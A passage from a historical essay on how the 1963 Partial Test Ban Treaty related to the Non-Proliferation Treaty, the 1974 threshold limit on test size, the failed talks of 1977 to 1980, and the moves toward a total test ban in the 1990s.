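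The 1961 resolution called for a treaty between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) describes it as the first NPT bargain. The General Assembly passed the matter to a new committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. By early 1962 there was an outline of the NPT and a place for the superpowers to negotiate it, so neither came from the partial ban of 1963. The public argument about testing had helped by giving Aiken an audience in 1958, but it was about ongoing tests, not a treaty to limit them.

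### Kennedy's fear and the German question

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said that by the 1970s the United States might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Only four countries had tested one when he spoke. According to Burr and Montford, limiting this spread was one of his central motives for a test ban. The National Security Archive (2019) describes the ban as one of several American measures with this aim, including export controls and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear programs.

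Soviet leaders had a similar interest, and American officials knew it. In March 1958, State Department analysts suggested that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb while giving up relatively little. In August 1962, Secretary of State Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that the two governments disagreed about which new nuclear states would be the most dangerous but would both be better off with none. The shared interest therefore predated the partial ban and helped to produce it.

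The Soviet Union saw West Germany as the most dangerous candidate for nuclear weapons. Cameron makes this the main connection between the partial ban and the NPT. He follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues that the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 grew partly out of Soviet fear that a nuclear-armed West Germany would try to reverse Germany's division. Rusk thought that Moscow might treat a West German nuclear force as a reason for war. Kennedy considered trading a West German promise to stay non-nuclear for Soviet guarantees of Western rights in Berlin, but before the Cuban crisis he was unwilling to confront the West German government directly.

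The partial ban let him approach the problem indirectly. A non-nuclear country that signed it would find it much harder to develop a weapon, and Bonn could sign alongside other countries without being singled out. American and Soviet officials also came to an unwritten understanding. West Germany would have less reason to want the bomb if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and it had reason not to build one if it wanted Berlin protected. Washington agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, which reassured Bonn and gave it something to lose. Trachtenberg calls the result a "web of understandings."

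This is the most specific explanation anyone has offered of how the test ban could have led to later agreements, and it provides some record of the link between them. One weakness is that West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so the partial ban reinforced an existing commitment. Historians also still disagree about whether the West German government seriously wanted a bomb. And American officials did not consider the matter closed. In January 1965, a government committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, concluded that if countries such as India acquired nuclear weapons, it would be "unrealistic to hope" that Germany and other European states would not follow.

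The understanding also depended on continued American weapons development. Secretary of Defense McNamara told the Senate that the partial ban could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. He privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should keep expanding their forces. Cameron argues that such improvements persuaded allies that the United States could still defend them, which reduced their interest in having their own nuclear weapons.

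If Cameron is right, the underground tests that critics hold against the partial ban helped the NPT somewhat. A total ban might have alarmed the West German government more. But it is hard to measure how much improved warheads reassured that government, and Cameron thinks the military value of the American advantage was highly contestable. The troops in Germany were probably more reassuring than the warheads.

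### China's bomb and the NATO fleet

Kennedy's advisers also hoped the ban would put pressure on China. Bundy called a Chinese bomb "the greatest single threat to the status quo." The historian Gordon Chang, discussed in Wang (2020), argues that the pursuit of a test ban was the culmination of an American effort to divide China from the Soviet Union. Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese program. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

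The treaty widened a split between Moscow and Beijing that had begun years earlier. Beijing regarded the treaty as directed against China. The wider split may have helped the NPT, because a Soviet government that had already quarreled with its largest ally over one nuclear agreement with Washington had less to lose by making another.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The CIA described the country as near the margin of bare subsistence, yet it had built a nuclear weapon, and other countries could now expect to do the same. The Gilpatric committee, which reported three months later, warned that the spread of nuclear weapons would erode American influence in Asia, the Middle East and eventually Europe. The test strengthened the case for a treaty directly against proliferation, in part because the 1963 ban had clearly not been enough.

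Negotiations on the NPT began in 1965 and soon stalled over an American plan for a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. A council of the participating states would control the fleet, but the United States could veto any use of the missiles. Washington wanted to give West Germany a role in nuclear defense without giving it a bomb. The Soviet Union considered the plan a step toward West German control of nuclear weapons and wanted the NPT to forbid such a force.

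The partial ban did not address this dispute. It bars its parties from helping anyone else carry out a banned test, but not from giving an ally a finished weapon, training its crews or sharing control of a fleet. The dispute lasted through 1965 and well into 1966, two to three years after the partial ban had supposedly shown that the superpowers could work together.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the dispute in the second half of 1966. The Soviet government accepted a Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO body for consultation on nuclear policy in which West Germany would have a permanent seat. It also let Washington drop the fleet plan without publicly renouncing it. The United States loosened the language of the NPT's first two articles, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, so that they would not prohibit the existing practice of training allied crews to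 deliver American-controlled weapons in wartime. Late in the year, the Soviets stopped pressing for wording that would explicitly ban the practice.

Cameron attributes the compromise to new evidence that India was moving toward a bomb while China continued testing. India had joined the partial ban in 1963, but the two governments that wrote the ban evidently did not expect it to keep India from building a bomb.

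### The text of the NPT

After settling the NATO question, the negotiators still had to win over states without nuclear weapons. The History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* describes long negotiations over Article III, which requires those states to accept IAEA inspection of their civil nuclear material. Many of these states also wanted the nuclear powers to disarm. Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but not to conclude any. Cameron, drawing on Matthew Harries's work, says that enough governments considered the NPT's security benefits more important than firm promises of disarmament.

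The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign. France and China stayed out until 1992, and West Germany did not ratify it until 1975.

The inspections help explain why the superpowers could agree on the NPT but not on a total test ban, which would have required inspectors on Soviet territory. NPT inspectors go to countries without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to open its own weapons program. Doty thought the partial ban had introduced the two powers to "verified restraint," but the NPT mostly verifies the restraint of other countries.

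The partial ban's influence on the NPT is easiest to see in the wording. The NPT's withdrawal clause repeats the "extraordinary events" formula that negotiators agreed on in Moscow, and adds that a party must say what those events are. Its amendment rules, like the partial ban's, give a veto to each nuclear power that is a party. The NPT also covers "other nuclear explosive devices," much as the partial ban covers "any other nuclear explosion."

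The NPT's preamble cites the partial ban and repeats its promise of further talks on a total ban. By 1968, the nuclear powers had been testing underground for five years without serious talks on stopping. Repeating the promise required nothing new of them at the time, but it made a total ban part of the bargain with states that had given up the bomb. Those states reminded the nuclear powers of the promise when they met to extend the NPT in 1995.

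These borrowings saved the drafters some work and argument, since a negotiator can defend wording by pointing out that the other side has already accepted it. But the NPT's hardest problems were NATO nuclear sharing, inspection and disarmament, and the partial ban offered no wording for any of them.

### One cause for both treaties

Jonathan Hunt connects the two treaties differently, as laws of a closed club of nuclear powers. Discussing his 2022 history, *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt (2023) describes a "counter-revolution" by these powers, who wanted to preserve their dominance by keeping the number of nuclear states small. The New Books Network's summary of the book says that a perceived threat to their preeminence drove Washington, Moscow and London to support both the partial ban and the NPT, along with the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America.

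Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, reach a similar view from the history of the Cold War in Europe. They argue that the danger of mutual destruction made both superpowers more willing to accept the existing order. In their view, the partial ban also separated diplomacy from the popular wish for reform, leaving détente as a "thin, elite veneer" of stability between great powers. If so, governments were no longer responding mainly to the same pressures, which would help explain why arms control agreements continued while the movement against testing declined.

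If the wish to keep their position was the cause of both treaties, the NPT could have been agreed without the partial ban. Much of the record supports this. Aiken's bargain, the Geneva committee and Rusk's conversation with the Soviet ambassador all came before August 1963. The Chinese test and the alarm about India would have happened anyway.

Cameron accepts most of this. He describes the partial ban, the NPT and the missile agreements of 1972 as responses to a series of threats to superpower dominance, and he quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who wrote that such agreements served a joint interest in "the existing distribution of power." But he also thinks the partial ban had a separate effect, because it helped settle the German question for a time. The two explanations are compatible, because the same motive can lead governments to make both treaties even if the first also removes an obstacle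 to the second.

How large an obstacle the partial ban removed depends on what would have happened in Germany without it. The most likely alternative in 1963, a voluntary halt to atmospheric tests, would have required no commitment from West Germany. The superpowers would have needed another way to include West Germany in a non-nuclear arrangement, and the dispute over the NATO fleet might have been worse. They might well have found a way, since West Germany depended on American protection and both superpowers wanted the same result. It is reasonable to conclude that the partial ban made the NPT somewhat easier to reach, and perhaps somewhat earlier, but that the NPT did not depend on it.

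Hunt's account also raises a doubt about the word "stepping-stone." The NPT was a step toward fewer nuclear states but not obviously toward fewer nuclear weapons, since the states that already had them kept building more. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear non-proliferation office, makes this point in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Hunt's history, arguing that the nuclear powers were never seriously committed to disarmament and regard the division into nuclear haves and have-nots as permanent.

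### Did the partial ban slow proliferation?

A separate claim is that the partial ban itself kept countries from getting the bomb. It could have done so by forcing them to test underground, which was more expensive, or by making any testing more politically damaging. Kennedy's advisers were unsure about this. Some recognized that a new nuclear state could develop its weapons underground, but they thought the attempt was worth making. Macmillan had warned Eisenhower in 1959 that allowing any tests would leave a loophole for such countries.

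Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 Kennedy feared. Carlson mentions predictions from the 1960s of 30 or more. The difference is weak evidence that any particular treaty worked, because Kennedy was describing a possibility, the predictions may have been too high, and alliances, cost and the NPT all discouraged proliferation.

A better test is to follow the countries that worried American officials at the time. Cameron reports that McNamara named seven countries, besides West Germany, that might soon acquire nuclear weapons. The table shows what happened in all eight.

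| Country | Partial ban | NPT | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Refused | Joined in 1992 | First test in 1964 |
| India | Joined | Refused | First test in 1974 |
| Israel | Joined | Refused | Built without an acknowledged test |
| South Africa | Joined | Joined in 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them |
| Australia | Joined | Joined in 1973 | None |
| Japan | Joined | Joined in 1976 | None |
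| Sweden | Joined | Joined in 1970 | None |
| West Germany | Joined | Joined in 1975 | None |

Seven of the eight joined the partial ban, and three of those seven built nuclear weapons anyway. Other governments could learn very little about a country's intentions from its joining. Joining the NPT was a better guide, though partly because countries that wanted the bomb stayed out. South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons.

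China is the treaty's clearest failure. The treaty came too late to affect a program that was about to succeed, and the states that drafted it had no means of forcing China to comply. After its first test, China carried out 22 more in the atmosphere. These tests may have damaged its reputation, but there is no sign that the treaty delayed them.

France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so the ban could only have slowed its development of a hydrogen bomb. France tested one in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in 1968, five years after refusing to sign. France and China, the only two countries to refuse the treaty while running active test programs, were thus the two whose weapons it might have restricted most.

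Another gap in a test ban is that it stops a country from getting nuclear weapons only if the country has to test them first. A simple design may not need a test. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested that type. Israel joined the partial ban and has never acknowledged a test, but it is generally believed to have had a usable weapon by the late 1960s. The treaty may have given Israel one more reason to keep its program quiet, but American pressure and the risk of provoking its neighbors were probably stronger reasons.

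The partial ban affected where new nuclear states tested. After China, every country that openly tested its first nuclear device did so underground: India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. By then an atmospheric test would have brought fallout and much wider condemnation. This benefited people downwind, but it moved testing underground rather than stopping it, as had already happened in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

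The partial ban did little to constrain a determined government, as India's case shows. India made the first proposal to ban testing, in 1954, and joined the partial ban at once. When it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974, it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The partial ban would have forbidden the same explosion in the open air, whatever India called it, but it allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border.

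## The 1974 limit on test size and the failed talks of 1977 to 1980

When India exploded its device in May 1974, an American delegation had just arrived in Moscow to negotiate a limit on the size of underground tests. Almost eleven years earlier, in the preamble to the partial ban, the parties had promised further talks on ending all tests. Relations between the superpowers had since improved, and in 1972 they had agreed to limit missile defenses and some offensive missiles, but the Moscow talks did not cover a full test ban.

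Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, gave the official explanation in 1972. He said that the United States was prepared in principle for a total test ban and that the debate about inspection had been the obstacle. Frank Barnaby, the director of SIPRI, disagreed in *The Test Ban Treaty* (Delcoigne, 1973), a set of articles for the treaty's tenth anniversary. He wrote that the powers had held no substantial negotiations on underground tests in a decade, and that, politically, verification "need no longer be considered a serious barrier."

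### The 1973 hearing

On 1 May 1973, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on a resolution, supported by 33 senators, that urged Nixon to propose a total test ban. It also asked him to offer to halt underground tests immediately, for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The testimony, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1973), shows how much the inspection problem had changed since 1963.

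Seismologists now had a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Both send some waves through the earth's interior and others along its surface, but an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with interior waves of the same strength. By comparing the two kinds of waves, analysts could identify an explosion instead of only ruling out earthquakes. The United States had spent about $300 million on this research. It had also built large groups of instruments in Montana, Alaska and Norway that could separate signals arriving from different directions.

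Stephen Lukasik, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, testified that a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock registered at about magnitude 4.0, close to the limit of what distant stations could reliably monitor. In softer rock, the signal would be about a third as strong. A few earthquakes still looked like explosions, and waves from an earthquake could hide the waves from another event.

Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that inspections could do little about the remaining uncertainty. Inspectors need a site to visit, so they are useful only when instruments detect an event but cannot identify it. He thought this now applied only to explosions between about half a kiloton and a few kilotons. Even then, a cheater could bury the device deep enough to keep radioactive gas from reaching the surface. Satellite photographs would settle most doubtful cases by showing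 that nobody had been drilling in the area. The Soviet Union had accepted such monitoring in the 1972 missile agreements and promised not to interfere with it.

Scoville also cited an estimate by Jack Evernden, the disarmament agency's seismologist, that a better network might leave only about ten unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.0, compared with an estimate of 75 in 1963. If one of the ten events were a hidden test, three random inspections would have a 30 percent chance of reaching it, up from 4 percent in 1963. If five were hidden tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 92 percent, up from 19 percent. Khrushchev's old offer of three inspections would therefore have more than met the standard Washington set in 1960, and for much smaller explosions.

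The American position had not changed to match. Senator Edward Kennedy quoted Philip Farley, acting director of the disarmament agency, as saying that the government had not had occasion to formally review the number of inspections it wanted since asking for seven in 1963. If inspections had been the last obstacle to a total ban, officials would have had good reason to review that number. W. Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the partial ban, told the senators that anyone still demanding inspections was trying to block a treaty.

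That was too harsh on some of the officials. Farley testified that the military disadvantages of a total ban would be acceptable if other countries stopped testing too. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, pointed out that American intelligence had seen no sign of Soviet preparations before the tests of 1961. But he also set a standard for detection that seismologists might never meet, since he considered a one-kiloton test very significant and thought that even a quarter of a kiloton could sometimes matter.

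Foster said that instruments could identify smaller and smaller explosions, but that vigorous testing under the 1963 safeguards "has driven up the significance of smaller and smaller yields." Senator Clifford Case replied that on this view "we will never get to where we are going."

Foster's remark is unusually direct evidence for the ceiling reading because he was describing how the testing program promised in return for the partial ban had made a total ban harder to accept. But he opposed the resolution, so he had a reason to stress the value of small tests. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, told the same hearing that warhead design was mature and that further tests would mostly bring refinements. He thought improvements in missile accuracy mattered more.

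The subcommittee's chairman, Edmund Muskie, offered evidence that the partial ban had relieved public pressure for further limits. He compared testing with air pollution, which Congress acted on once people realized they could not escape it. He said fear of fallout had produced the partial ban in the same way, but by removing that fear "we may have created an obstacle to further progress." Muskie said this while trying to win support for a total ban, which makes him a better witness than someone explaining decades later why there wasn't one.

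### A limit of 150 kilotons

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation at the negotiations, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that Moscow was publicly pressing for a total ban, while Washington resisted because it was concerned about verification and the reliability of its warheads.

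Soviet weapons officials were less eager to stop testing. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that they first wanted to be allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at smaller sizes. The delegates found this scheme too hard to monitor and doubted they could defend megaton tests to the rest of the world. They left the size limit blank for the two leaders to fill in.

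William Hyland, a former deputy to Kissinger, told Timerbaev how the leaders chose the limit. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger thought this too high and agreed with Foreign Minister Gromyko on 200. At the summit, Nixon proposed 150 and Brezhnev accepted. This account is second-hand, but Ifft also remembers Defense Department officials asking for a higher limit than the State Department wanted.

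Both sides could accept a limit of 150 kilotons partly because neither had much further need for larger tests. Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s both had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, including those for multiple-warhead missiles. Large tests in Nevada were also causing trouble by shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, which gave the laboratories 21 months to finish their larger tests. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976, including three between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He counts 13 American tests, including one from 1971. Both counts include tests from before the signing, but Norris and Cochran's yield estimates show a rush afterwards, with the American tests of 1975 and 1976 releasing more energy than those of the next sixteen years combined.

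The treaty had no similar effect on the number of tests. The American total was the same in 1977 as in 1976, and the Soviet total rose. Critics who said the treaty allowed most of the tests anyone wanted were therefore largely right. It did prevent later designers from testing large new warheads at full yield, but by then the laboratories had already tested the ones they cared about most.

Ifft recalls that the 1974 treaty had few supporters in the United States. Arms control advocates considered it a diversion that would delay a total ban, and those who favored testing feared it would lead to one.

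### Checking the limit

A limit on yield is in one way harder to police than a total ban. Under a total ban, monitors only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place, but under the 1974 treaty they also had to measure its yield. That was difficult because the same explosion produces a stronger signal in granite than in softer rock.

The two governments therefore agreed to exchange information they had kept secret. Each would describe the boundaries and geology of its test sites and give the yield, time and place of two past explosions in each distinct type of ground. Seismologists could then compare the known yields with the signals they had recorded and correct their estimates for other tests.

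They were to exchange this information when they ratified the treaty, but ratification stalled. In 1976, both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, so for years they followed it without the data they had agreed were needed to check compliance. American critics soon accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact and said the treaty did not guarantee verification.

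Much of this dispute came from a measurement error. The hard rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. British seismologists corrected for the difference better than their American colleagues, and Ifft writes that experts eventually accepted the British estimates. It is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

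The two governments resumed work on verifying the 1974 treaty after 1986, when President Reagan proposed improving its verification before any talks on ending tests. They settled on a method that measures yield at the test site instead of with distant seismometers. A crew drills a second hole near the one containing the device and lowers a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels upward, and the crew calculates the yield from the speed of the crushing. In August and September 1988, Soviet and American teams each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, with new rules that also allowed on-site inspections and seismic stations in both countries.

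The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the 1974 treaty helped lay the groundwork for the total ban of 1996. It did get both governments used to foreign inspectors at their most secret sites, but most of the cooperation came more than a decade after the signing. Precise methods for measuring the size of tests are of little use under a total ban, and the unfinished work on the treaty gave Reagan an alternative to negotiating one.

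### The talks of 1977 to 1980

Jimmy Carter wanted a total ban on nuclear tests more than any president since Kennedy. He proposed a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones, and other countries would be encouraged to join (quoted in Leonard 2017, a Columbia University thesis on Carter's policy). He hoped the halt would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the disarmament agency, stressed to him the importance of a ban, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

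The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks in Geneva in October 1977, and the Soviets soon made several concessions. One concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers used for jobs such as making underground storage chambers for gas. A total ban that exempted these explosions would have left an obvious way to test weapons. The Soviet Union had already agreed, in a companion treaty of 1976, to let American observers attend its largest peaceful explosions. In November 1977, Brezhnev offered to suspend all of them if a test ban was agreed. Timerbaev dates the last Soviet peaceful explosion to 1988.

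Moscow also agreed in principle to ten seismic stations on Soviet territory, built to reveal any tampering. The stations would have recorded small explosions much better than instruments outside the country could. The three governments dropped the idea of a yearly quota of on-site inspections. Instead, a government that suspected a test could ask to visit the site, and the other side would have to give reasons if it refused. This was a weaker right than a guaranteed number of visits, but it ended the old argument over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

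Opposition inside the American government did not ease as verification improved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records that in March 1977, before the talks began, the Chiefs advised that a total ban was not in the country's best interests, partly because of its potential effect on military capabilities. More inspections could not have resolved this objection, because it was to giving up tests.

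A former chief scientific adviser to the British government wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that the two American weapons laboratories also opposed the ban, which threatened jobs there. Carter's chief negotiator, Herbert York, had to work with a delegation that included representatives of the Joint Chiefs. The British delegation had a similar problem because its technical adviser took instructions from Victor Macklen, a defense ministry scientist who, according to York, "was adamantly opposed to a test-ban."

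The opponents' main technical argument was that warheads deteriorate and that only tests could show whether old ones still worked. Defects had appeared in a few types of warhead, but governments rarely tested to check for them. Scoville told the senators in 1973 that, according to a Pentagon official, the United States had never tested a stockpiled weapon solely to check its reliability, at least up to July 1971. The British adviser had never heard of such a test in his own country either, and he asked whether anyone who found a dud would then test all the rest.

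Under this pressure, Carter cut the proposed length of the treaty to five years and then to three. A shorter treaty would have made it easier for the laboratories to keep their test teams together and resume testing, but it would also have been a weaker sign to other countries that the nuclear powers meant to stop.

The talks slowed in 1979 because Moscow insisted that Britain accept ten seismic stations on its own territory and dependencies, and Britain would accept only one. This dispute had little to do with detecting Soviet tests. Margaret Thatcher became prime minister that May. York writes that officials opposed to the ban had already briefed her and that she did nothing to help when difficulties arose. Carter was also giving priority to a new treaty on long-range missiles, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended whatever chance either treaty had in the Senate. The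 last negotiating session ended in November 1980, and Reagan did not resume the talks.

The British adviser blamed officials who did not want a ban and leaders who let them control the talks. His explanation is persuasive for the slow progress of 1977 and 1978, but he supported a ban and says little about Moscow's part. The Soviet demand for ten British stations and the invasion of Afghanistan would have endangered a treaty even if every American official had supported it.

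### How much of the opposition came from the 1963 treaty?

By 1978, the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to seismic stations on its territory and to a procedure for requesting inspections, and seismologists could identify much smaller explosions than in 1963. The Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories still opposed a comprehensive ban. The main obstacle inside the American government had become the value of continued testing, as the ceiling reading would predict.

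But much of that interest in testing predated the partial ban. In 1959, Macmillan wrote in his diary that American weapons officials were "very keen to go on indefinitely with experiments (large and small)." The Joint Chiefs had also opposed a total ban before the treaty, and American underground testing had already peaked in 1962. If there had been only a voluntary halt to atmospheric tests instead of a treaty, the laboratories would probably still have learned most of the same things about small explosions.

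The Soviet Union does not fit the ceiling reading well. It had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, so its program owed far more to the 1963 exemption for underground testing than the American one did. If that exemption had created the main resistance to a total ban, Moscow should have been the harder side to persuade. Instead, it made the larger concessions in 1977 and 1978, while its own testing was near its peak. Soviet weapons officials also wanted to keep testing, as their requests in 1974 show, but they had no Senate to appeal to. The American military had more power to obstruct a treaty because a president needed the votes of 67 senators, many of whom would listen to the Joint Chiefs.

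The 1963 treaty strengthened that position but did not create it. The safeguards turned the military's wish to keep testing into a government commitment, which Foster was still citing ten years later. The end of fallout also left supporters of a total ban with little public anger to counter the Chiefs' advice. These effects probably made a total ban somewhat less likely in the 1970s, but even without the partial ban, a president who wanted a total one would have faced much the same opposition from the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs.

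## From the 1991 amendment conference to the total ban of 1996 and its standing today

After the talks of 1977 to 1980 failed, governments without nuclear weapons tried to get a total ban by amending the partial one. Article II of the 1963 treaty lets any party propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties ask for a conference to consider it, the three original governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, now Russia) must call one. Passing the amendment is much harder because it needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three original governments, so any one of the three can block it.

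Unusually, an amendment would have bound every party, even those that had voted against it, once a majority had ratified it, again including the original three. India and Israel, which had joined the partial ban but not the NPT, could have stayed out of a new treaty, but an amendment would have required them to give up underground tests or openly withdraw from the partial ban.

### The conference of January 1991

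In August 1988, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed extending the treaty's ban to underground tests. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the CTBT, traces the plan to Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of elected legislators. The group spent the next two years persuading about 40 governments to request a conference.

Delegates met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, according to the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States parties to the Treaty* (1990). The American and British governments had made clear that they would veto the amendment. Its supporters therefore proposed that the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, keep consulting governments and perhaps reconvene the meeting later. The proposal passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly by NATO members. The United States and Britain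 voted against it but could not veto it because it was procedural.

In Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1991 vol 199 c575W* (1991), a British minister explained his government's vote by saying that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was a better forum for the subject. That was not the whole reason, since Britain and the United States were also the main opponents of test ban negotiations in Geneva, according to Johnson. That autumn, the British delegate told a United Nations committee that Britain would still need to conduct some underground tests.

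In December, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991) by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. But the treaty's parties never adopted the amendment itself. The conference gave Alatas a reason to keep raising the subject and gave independent researchers an audience for a detailed plan to verify a total ban. It got little press coverage because the Gulf War began while the delegates were meeting. Neither the United States nor Britain changed its position because of the conference.

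### Protests at the test sites

Pressure on the testing programs had more effect. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. The United States did not follow, and he resumed testing after 19 months, in February 1987. During the halt, scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations around the test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Using chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, they showed that instruments at this range could detect a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, even one muffled in a cavity. Negotiators had worried about such muffling since 1959.

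In February 1989, two underground explosions near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular Kazakh poet, used a television appearance to call for a march, and tens of thousands of people came. The campaign that followed took the name Nevada–Semipalatinsk in solidarity with Americans who protested at the Nevada test site. Local doctors collected data on illness in nearby villages. Johnson writes that many observers credit Suleimenov with forcing Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. Kazakhstan's government closed the site in August 1991.

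The Soviet Union still had a test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. In October 1990, four Greenpeace campaigners landed there, found old test shafts and measured high levels of radioactivity before the authorities arrested them. Later that month, the Soviet Union exploded a device at the site in what turned out to be its last nuclear test. A few weeks later in Nevada, four protesters reached the site of a British test six minutes before the planned explosion and delayed it for several hours. Greenpeace also sailed to the French test site at Moruroa, in the South Pacific, and found traces of plutonium in its samples.

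Most of these campaigns were about contamination. At Moruroa, Greenpeace emphasized the environment because the French public strongly supported having nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the partial ban eased public pressure against testing by removing the fallout that had alarmed people. Protesters made headway against underground tests when they could show that these also leaked.

Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban from 1988 to 1992, so she may give protesters too much credit. The Soviet government was also running out of money and losing control of Kazakhstan, where the campaign against testing had become a nationalist cause. The Soviets already had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons, and testing in the Arctic was expensive. A similar protest ten years earlier would probably have achieved much less.

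### Three governments stop testing

Gorbachev announced a new moratorium on 5 October 1991. France's was more surprising, because in the autumn of 1991 the French delegate at the United Nations was still saying that a test ban could only result from disarmament, not be a precondition for it. The following March, Green candidates won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections, at the expense of President François Mitterrand's Socialists. Mitterrand suspended French tests on 8 April 1992. He added that France would have to keep up its defenses if the other nuclear powers were "stubborn," so he probably expected to resume testing before long.

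The American moratorium came from Congress. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, and his secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, lobbied against it. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached it to a bill funding energy and water projects, including some in states that Bush needed in the 1992 election. It passed the Senate by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. Bush could not reject the moratorium without vetoing the whole bill, and he signed it on 2 October 1992.

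The law stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 before 30 September 1996, the date by which the government was to seek a total ban. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, an obstacle that had worried every president since Eisenhower. The sponsors avoided it by cutting off money for tests, which Congress can do with an ordinary majority.

The moratorium nearly ended in 1993. When President Bill Clinton's senior advisers first met to discuss it, the deputy head of the disarmament agency was, by his own account, the only one to argue that more tests were unnecessary. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked for time to hear from the weapons laboratories and outside scientists, and concluded that the existing warheads did not need testing. The law also discouraged resuming tests because it allowed safety tests only if the government planned to build the resulting improvements into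 its weapons, which would have been expensive. Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July. Britain, which tested in Nevada and already had a device in a shaft there, had to stop too.

Five weeks later, on 10 August 1993, the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a total ban.

### The 1995 bargain over the NPT

The United States, Britain, France and Russia also wanted the other members of the NPT to agree to make it permanent. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years because some of the countries that negotiated it had doubted that it would work. Its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, and for how long.

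Many other members thought the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain. The NPT's preamble repeated the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests, and at a review conference in 1990, Mexico and its allies insisted on a firm commitment to negotiate a ban. The United States refused, and the conference ended without a final document, a sign that the extension could run into trouble over the same issue.

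As the decision approached, the nuclear powers made concessions in Geneva. In January 1995, the United States dropped a proposal to let countries leave the test ban easily after ten years. On 6 April, less than two weeks before the NPT conference opened, Britain and France withdrew a demand for occasional "safety tests." On 11 May, the members of the NPT made the treaty permanent and, as part of the same package, agreed to complete a total test ban "no later than 1996." Until then, the nuclear powers were to show "utmost restraint" in testing.

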